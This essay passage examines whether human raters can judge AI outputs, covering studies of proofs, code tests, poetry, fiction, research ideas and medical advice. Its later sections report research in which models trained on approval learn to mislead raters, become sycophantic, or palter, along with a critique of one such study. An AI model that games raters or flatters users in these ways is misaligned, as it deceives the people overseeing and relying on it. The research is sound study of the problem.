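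A proof can also look rigorous but be wrong. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the grading model sometimes gave high marks to solutions that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. A hurried human grader could easily make the same mistake.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code mainly by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Such a test is quick and needs no judgement, but it covers only the inputs that someone chose. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099 but the wrong one for 1900 and 2100, so a tester who tried only recent years would miss the fault.

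If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 20 random tests will miss it 98 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of catching it requires about 3,000 tests. Random testing doesn't help against a fault that appears only on an input known to an attacker, which is why Leike worried about code that might be malicious.

Code can also work and still be unfit to use. The maintainers of a shared project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that other people can understand and alter later. They may reject a change because it duplicates something the project already has, slows down another part or stores passwords carelessly. A user who uploads a picture to Wei's photo-sharing site and sees it appear still doesn't know how the site stores passwords. A maintainer has to read the code to find such problems, and may overlook errors, as readers of prose do.

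### Answers missing from the specification

Tests can also be too strict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked language models to judge whether programs were correct and to write tests for the same tasks. The models judged fairly well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.90 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a judge accepts every correct program and no wrong one. But their tests accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of the correct programs, because the tests imposed requirements that were not in the task description.

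The researchers found a similar problem with lists of acceptable answers, where the models mostly erred by leaving answers out. When the models reviewed such lists, they noticed a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. A reviewer only has to recognise that a wrong entry is wrong, but she has to think of a missing entry herself, so being better at recognising answers than producing them doesn't help her find it. The experiment tested models, but the same reason should apply to people who review an answer key or a marking guide.

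Incomplete lists matter when developers use them to train a model, because the model then gets no reward for a good answer that is missing from the list. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on a quite accurate model-written list instead of a complete one lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. For a task about the meanings of words, the loss was 18.5 points, measured against a dictionary that is itself incomplete.

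The models had written their tests and lists without reasoning first. When one of them could reason first, it closed almost the whole gap on lists that followed a simple rule, but reasoning did not reliably improve the tests. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a program already known to be correct worked better. This cut wrongful rejections from between 58 and 92 per cent to 5 per cent or less, though only 5 to 39 per cent of the test sets remained. This method requires a correct program, which people may not have for a task they cannot do themselves.

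### When a check can replace trust

A person can rely on an answer without trusting whoever produced it if the check is sound, she has the resources to carry it out, and it covers what she wants from the answer.

A sound check never accepts a wrong answer, even when someone searches for one that will pass. It may reject some correct answers. Lean, for example, rejects any proof with a missing step, even if every mathematician could fill it in. This makes more work for the author but does not mislead the reader. A lenient check accepts some wrong answers, and speed does not make up for this, because a quick check lets a system try more wrong answers until one passes.

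Whether people can check an answer in practice depends partly on how much evidence comes with it. A 3-SAT solution needs no further evidence, but when a prose argument would take too long to read, a reviewer can demand a formal proof. Until recently, this was seldom practical. Hales estimates the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 years of human work, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems can therefore make some of their own work much easier to check, if people can state precisely what the work has to achieve.

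Coverage is usually the hardest condition to meet outside mathematics. A program can confirm the arithmetic in a drug dosage but not that the patient needs the drug, and a website can pass every test and still be unpleasant to use. In such cases a check can replace part of the rater's work, but she must judge the rest of the answer herself.

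## Can people judge writing, advice and ideas that they could not produce?

Most people who have never written a novel would say they can tell a good one from a bad one. If they are right, raters can steer a model towards prose far better than their own. This is hard to check because prose has no answer key. Researchers can compare a reader's choices with those of experts or with how an idea or a piece of advice turned out, or they can ask the reader again after longer study. Each of these standards can mislead. Experts may share a fashion, a good idea can fail because someone carried it out badly, and a reader who has spent a week on a poem may not want to admit that it is bad.

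### Poems that make sense

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it wrote for each. The computer scientist Davis (2024) reports in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that people then rated five poems by poets and five by ChatGPT on 14 qualities, such as beauty, originality and rhythm, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. According to Smithsonian Magazine, these readers knew nothing about who had written the poems, while other readers gave higher ratings if they believed that a person was the author, whether or not that was true.

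Porter and Machery think people liked the AI poems partly because those poems were easier to understand. When people explained their guesses about authorship, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Ease of reading seems to have swayed their judgment, although it is also reasonable to want a poem to make sense. Most participants had little interest in poetry, and about 90 per cent read it a few times a year at most.

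Davis read all 50 AI poems and found almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in them. He considers it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, because it is richer and gives the reader more to think about. But he accepts that someone may reasonably prefer the imitation, which is cheerful and shallow. He also points out that most of the chosen poets were difficult, and that Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better.

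Porter and Machery say that complex poems reward study. If so, when readers rate the poems, study them and rate them again, their ratings should shift in favour of the human-written ones. This experiment would check readers' first judgements against their own later opinions instead of a critic's, but the published comparison uses only first impressions.

People who are interested in poetry may still disagree with critics about which poems are good. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell, whom Davis quotes, the students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes, and one of them felt only "disgust" at a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell concluded that many lovers of poetry cannot tell good from bad. He also supposed that most of them would have admired the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name on it. This suggests that critics,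 too, may agree partly because they know who wrote each poem.

### Imitating novelists

A larger experiment used expert readers and did not tell any reader who or what had written each passage. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. They gave the writers and three AI models from 2024 the same instructions to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. In a second condition, they fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

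The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They saw one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for prompted models were calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

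| Task | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Experts and general readers disagreed sharply about the prompted models. Differences in taste could explain this for quality, but less easily for the style task, where readers had the original passage to compare with. The experts mostly agreed with one another about which excerpt was closer to it (a kappa of 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). General readers had a kappa of 0.10 and split almost evenly between human and AI, so they apparently missed something that the experts could see.

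General readers agreed even less about quality, with a kappa of 0.08. Two of them judging the same pair would have agreed roughly 55 per cent of the time. As a group, they still tended to prefer the AI's writing, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn that preference.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons readers gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often wrote that an excerpt was easier to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the inner life of the characters, and what an image or the shape of a sentence added to the meaning. Experts may notice these things because they have had to decide them in their own writing.

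But the experts could already write this kind of prose, so their agreement shows little about people who cannot. They had also come through similar programmes and may share a house style. However, they chose the fine-tuned models' imitations over their colleagues' work, which is some evidence that they were not just loyal to that style.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about AI fiction. They took 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers from five data sets, measured 17 features of each text, and fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. Those in the first, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability and varied vocabulary, while those in the second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how the emotional tone changed. A story could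 therefore be rated highly by one group and poorly by the other without either judging at random. However, most of the data sets had only one kind of reader, so some of the difference between the clusters may come from the stories they read.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz on which of two passages they preferred, and that 54 per cent chose the AI text. The lead is small, and the participants were self-selected. FlowingData (2026) points out that the passages were short and did not need to stay coherent for long, and expects that readers would probably still prefer human writers for longer ones. Raters usually judge short texts too, so their preferences may not carry over to a book.

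### Who wrote it is another question

Porter and Machery also asked participants which poems ChatGPT had written, and the participants did slightly worse than chance. News reports often conflated this result with the ratings, but people can be good at judging poems and bad at identifying who wrote them, or the reverse.

People guessed poorly even though the poems contained plenty of clues. Davis found a simple rule that classifies about 88 per cent of the poems correctly. It labels a poem as AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas with a plain rhyme scheme. He thinks people had the wrong idea of what AI poetry was like, and that five examples of each kind would have corrected it.

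Other studies of authorship disagree. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments and found no difference between the human and machine texts in how human they seemed. But about 98 per cent of the fragments came from machines. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human text, too few to rule out a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, by contrast, experts in medicine and experts in the humanities could both identify ChatGPT's essays, largely from their language and style.

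Guesses about authorship can still affect judgements of quality in a blind test. Among the expert readers of fiction, an excerpt was less likely to win if AI-detection software rated it as clearly machine-written. The readers may have disliked its clichés, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote it and marked it down for that. Clichés and two other measured features of style accounted for only about a quarter of the effect. After the AI models were fine-tuned, the software detected only 3 per cent of their excerpts, down from 97 per cent, and the effect largely disappeared.

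Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them when they had preferred AI writing. Some began to question their standards for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. These doubts came from learning that a machine had written the text, not from noticing anything new in it.

### Do judging and producing take the same skill?

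*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argued that people who cannot do something well often cannot recognise good work either, because both take the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when others do. If this were true of every task, people would rarely recognise good answers that they could not produce.

In their best-known result, students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, logic and grammar scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. A follow-up to the grammar test is closer to what a rater does. Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter graded five tests that other students had taken. Their grades correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. After seeing the other tests, the strong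 students raised their estimates of their own standing, but the weak students did not lower theirs.

The weak students were therefore worse judges, though they still had some ability to judge. Both groups could have been better at judging grammar than at using it, but the experiment does not show this because it compares people with one another.

Critics have mostly attacked the result about self-assessment. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that two ordinary facts could produce it. Most people think they are above average, and their guesses are only loosely related to their scores, partly because any short test involves luck. Suppose that everyone's estimate follows the same rule:

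estimated percentile = 66 + 0.1 × (actual percentile − 50)

Students at the 12th percentile will then put themselves at the 62nd, and students at the 88th will put themselves at the 70th. The weak students make much bigger errors, but they know no less about their own ability than the strong students do.

Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for the tests' unreliability weakened the pattern but did not remove it. In an experiment in their original paper, a short lesson in logic also made weak students' estimates of their own scores more accurate, which luck in the test does not explain. Later studies reached different conclusions. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 people without sorting them into quarters, and found no sign that low scorers were worse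 at judging their own intelligence. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2021), Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths used much larger samples on grammar and logic. Their data best fitted a model in which weak performers were also worse at telling which of their answers were right.

None of this applies to the graders, because the researchers compared their grades with other people's actual scores. But that result comes from just 36 students and barely reached statistical significance.

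Kruger and Dunning did not think their claim held everywhere. They pointed out that many people, including some coaches, understand basketball very well but could never dunk. Like Leike's sports spectators, these people lack strength or practice but have the knowledge needed to judge. A rater who can't write a correct legal argument because she doesn't know the law is much more like the weak grammar students.

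### Picking the best idea

People sometimes choose badly even among ideas they have produced themselves. *Productivity is not enough* (Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, 2006) compared groups that brainstormed together with the same number of people working separately. Those who worked separately came up with more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas they selected were no better. In both conditions, people chose about as well as if they had picked at random. In the formula for best-of-N selection, this means the correlation between the judges' preferences and quality was close to zero, so the extra ideas did not improve the final selection.

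In a second paper, from 2010, the three psychologists studied people who worked alone from start to finish. People favoured ideas that seemed feasible and desirable, at the expense of originality. When the researchers told them to choose creative ideas, they chose more original ones but were less satisfied with their choice. They could apparently recognise originality to some extent, but did not much want it. A developer who asks raters which idea is "better" may therefore get safe ideas, even from raters who would have picked the original ones if asked.

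### Research ideas, before and after

The quality of a research idea depends on what happens when someone tries it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas? (2024)*, more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from a language model. The reviewers judged the model's ideas to be more novel than the researchers' ideas, and slightly less feasible.

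In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out a random selection of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

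| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score after the work was done. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to papers rated less exciting.

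The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they read a proposal, they often wrote that it would be a strong paper if the experiments succeeded, and scored it roughly as if the experiments would succeed. They almost never mentioned missing comparisons or high computing costs until they saw a finished project. Some AI proposals also included steps that were too expensive to carry out, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to rate outputs. The researchers replaced such human evaluations with automatic ones in six projects, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions.

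The people who carried out the AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas, which may explain part of the drop. But reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally well, and gave their code the same average score.

The second set of scores are still opinions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used a firmer standard, testing experts' judgements against benchmark results. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs of methods from published papers, choosing the one they thought had done better on a set of benchmarks. Their majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 per cent. The pairs were also harder than the full test set. A language model fine-tuned on the results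 of past research got 64.4 per cent of them right, compared with 77 per cent of the full set.

Each expert agreed with the majority of their group about 75 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the figure. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 per cent of the time, so the experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. They did share a tendency to choose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

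These experts write the kind of ideas they were judging, so a lack of skill at producing ideas cannot explain their poor results. The written ideas did not yet contain the information the experts needed to judge them. Someone with no research experience would have the same problem and less knowledge.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents write research papers for their evaluations, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. One possible reason for such a gap is that developers can train a model on thousands of automatically checked answers, but only on human opinion when the task is to find a promising question.

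### Advice from a stranger

People ask for professional advice because they could not have worked it out themselves, so they are judging answers they can't produce. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors on a health website and others from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate.

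The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about the same as the doctors'. They may therefore have noticed some difference in quality between the accurate and inaccurate AI answers, but they were still about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors' advice.

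The standard in this study is firmer than in the studies of fiction. A reader who enjoys a story that critics dislike has still enjoyed it, whereas a patient who is satisfied with the wrong dose has made a mistake. She can judge whether the advice is clear, polite and relevant to her question, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it is right.

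## How often do raters accept wrong answers, and does training on their approval make it worse?

A rater who approves a chatbot's wrong medical advice can affect more people than a patient who trusts it, because developers may use the rater's approval to train the model, which then gives similar advice to others. Many experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers from a fixed set. Far fewer have trained a model on people's approval and then asked people to judge its new answers, and critics dispute the best-known of these.

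### Wrong answers in a fixed set

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical thinking test. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a certain assumption. Each answer had a short analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the analysis intact.

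The table gives the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often people accepted the answers. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the last column is d', calculated from the two rates.

| Length of answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% (58–87%) | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% (29–64%) | 1.0 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% (51–83%) | 0.3 |

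People accepted short wrong answers about as often as short correct ones. They did best with medium-length answers, but this may have little to do with length. The seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, so each length had only two or three, and one unusually easy error could account for much of the difference.

The high false-alarm rate is more striking, because the conclusion contradicted the analysis just above it. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others trusted the analysis and accepted whatever conclusion followed. A model's own mistakes often start in the reasoning. That might make them easier to catch than these, because a reader has more places to find them, or harder, because the conclusion then usually fits the reasoning.

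Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can also affect their judgment. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma. People rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84. Those with a fallacy averaged 2.40 when people knew nothing about the author, 2.53 when the researchers said an AI had written them, and 3.35 when they said a person had. The comments were the same in each case, so the human label alone raised the average rating by almost a full point. Raters of AI outputs normally know that a machine wrote them, which should protect them from this mistake.

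Raters may respond to a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a model's outputs were. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also affected how they judged errors. The researchers concluded that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but underweight factual mistakes and inconsistency.

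### More time and more evidence

These people may have been careless, and might have caught more errors with enough time and access to other sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The freelancers first estimated which answer was right. Then they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

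People who did the research and saw GPT-4's answers were right 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, were right 73 per cent of the time.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answers during their research, even in the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. This also happened among those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people who confirmed any one of GPT-4's claims took that as support for its conclusion.

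We can't tell from a score of 74 per cent how many wrong answers people accepted. Someone who accepted 90 per cent of the correct answers and 74 per cent of the wrong ones could have scored 74 per cent. When a model is usually right, raters can score well even if they can't find its errors.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before answering. They were right 71 per cent of the time, less often than the model alone. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer to a question the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The researchers warn that neither method would work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

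Experts also give up right answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether any source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

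The table shows what they did when they and the system disagreed.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician right at first: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a source seemed to support the system, the physicians were much more likely to follow its answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their criterion became more lenient. They didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two rows was 12 points with a supporting source and 26 without one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, though, and the physicians themselves judged what counted as support, so those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more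 generously.

These physicians had produced the right answer minutes earlier and still approved a wrong one.

### How selection favours convincing errors

False alarms do not always spoil training. Training on approval makes each kind of answer more or less common depending on how often raters approve it. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance between approval and this penalty, then

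new share of answers ∝ old share × exp(λ × approval rate)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and λ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 40 per cent of the time, makes an obvious error 50 per cent of the time and a subtle error 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that raters approve 80 per cent of the correct answers, 10 per cent of the obvious errors and 90 per cent of the subtle errors, perhaps because the subtly wrong answer is simpler than the right one.

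| λ | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Answers approved | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 50% | 10% | 46% | 23% |
| 5 | 69% | 3% | 28% | 81% | 83% |
| 20 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 86% | 90% |

At λ = 5, training has made the model right much more often. Raters treat each kind of answer exactly as they did before, but the false-alarm rate has risen from 23 to 83 per cent because nearly all the remaining errors are subtle. At λ = 20, the model is right less often than at the start, yet raters approve more of its answers than ever.

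The outcome depends on whether raters approve any kind of error more often than correct answers. If they approved 70 per cent of the subtle errors instead of 90, enough training would remove almost all of them. If they approved 80 per cent, the same as for correct answers, the model would keep its starting ratio of four correct answers to every subtle error. Raters who accept many wrong answers can therefore still train an accurate model, as long as they approve correct answers more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out similar conditions under which preference data skews the reward and then changes the model's behaviour.

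In practice, the reward model adds mistakes of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied these by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain in the large model's score followed

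gain = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Optimisation did less damage when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

No people took part in that experiment, so it could not show whether people would also overrate the answers that the small reward models overrated. If people didn't, developers would notice the problem as soon as they read some outputs.

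### An experiment with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on stand-ins for human approval and then had people judge the answers. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question.
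- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every one of a set of tests, 34 on average. The 10 raters were students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes, and could run the program on inputs of their own.

The researchers had dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

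The reading task was run with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of raters in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the raters' later verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

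The table shows how the raters' judgements changed. The false-alarm rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
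| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became little or no more correct. With general chatbot preferences, correctness fell by 1.8 points.

The reading task was hard even before training, when raters were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and look up what they could. They often noticed when an argument changed sides halfway through or cited something irrelevant. After training, fewer arguments had such obvious faults. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

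In the programming task, raters often began by looking for familiar mistakes, and they found fewer in programs from the trained model. They could sometimes see the fault by reading a program if it was easy to follow. For programs that were harder to follow, they relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

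Between 71 and 90 per cent of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result was not due to a few gullible ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval. These models did give more correct answers, and the false-alarm rate rose much less. In the reading task, the arguments became less convincing and raters more often said they were unsure. This suggests that rewarding imitated approval, rather than training in general, caused the additional false alarms.

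### The missing stories

The main claim of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is that a standard form of RLHF can produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the paper's code and concluded that the training was far from standard.

Their most serious objection is that the reward models for the reading task scored answers during training without seeing the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. GPT-4o judged that the shortened text lacked the information needed for the right answer in 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer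 correctly, though it could still learn to argue plausibly. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They then re-ran the version with general chatbot preferences, which was the only one they had the computing power to test. First they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward went up and accuracy slightly down. Then they made three changes:

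1. Both the reward model and the model in training received the full story.
2. A newer model that could read longer texts, Llama 3.1, replaced Llama 2.
3. The model gave its reasoning before its answer, and the reward model received new instructions.

With these changes, accuracy rose from about half to more than 70 per cent. When Chandna and his co-authors shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Using the full stories therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while either the newer model or the new instructions stopped the fall in accuracy. They did not test those two changes separately. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the corrected model's wrong answers.

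The programming task had a milder version of the flaw. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. The critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect on programming.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they meant the reward models to be flawed. They wanted to imitate raters without time to check a long article, and they point out that many developers shorten texts because they lack computing power. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone or reward deception directly. They therefore consider it unintended that the models misled real people, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

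This reply addresses the objection about intent better than the objection about realism. A hurried rater who has the passage can still look up a quotation or notice that a character never said something, so her judgements would contain at least some information about which answer is correct. A reward model without the passage can't make those checks. In the example with subtle errors, a small preference for correct answers was enough to make training eventually work, so leaving out that information could change the result completely.

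The critique does not affect the raters' false-alarm rates. People with some relevant experience, a financial incentive and a few minutes accepted between 30 and 47 per cent of wrong answers before RLHF, and more afterwards. The experiment also shows that answers selected to score well with a poor imitation of a rater can also fool real raters, which Gao and his co-authors could not test. However, the experiment is weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF increases false alarms. The programming result is the more useful of the two for that question, because the reward carried some information about correctness and resembled what raters actually do, although the result comes from only ten raters and one small model.

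Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think this experiment provides little evidence about how strong that incentive is in practice.

### Models trained in the ordinary way

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) avoided an artificial set-up by studying two published models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

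Three other language models acted as raters, judging each answer once by itself and once with its explanation. Before DPO, Tulu's explanations led raters to reject 71.7 per cent of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had accepted without an explanation. After DPO, the figure was only 60.2 per cent. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to be among those whose explanations helped raters least, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch.

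The researchers think preference training made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. Selection could also produce the drop. As a model improves, it stops making its easy mistakes, and any errors on the problems it still gets wrong may be hard to see. Wen and his co-authors guarded against this by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

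It is also uncertain how well the model raters represent people. The researchers compared them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems and found moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.5). The students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9 per cent with one, so the explanations did not help them on average.

A model can also mislead raters without giving a wrong answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. A rater who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss most of these. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that got the top rating for satisfaction rose sharply to more than 80 per cent, and all four kinds became more common. On a set of political questions, weasel words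 increased by about 10 per cent and paltering by about 4 per cent.

### When the user is the rater

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five leading chatbots of the time showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In existing preference data, they also found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. In their tests, both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. However, Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma's team had told a model to write deceptive answers for the tests with people. These answers were therefore probably more persuasive than ordinary sycophantic ones.

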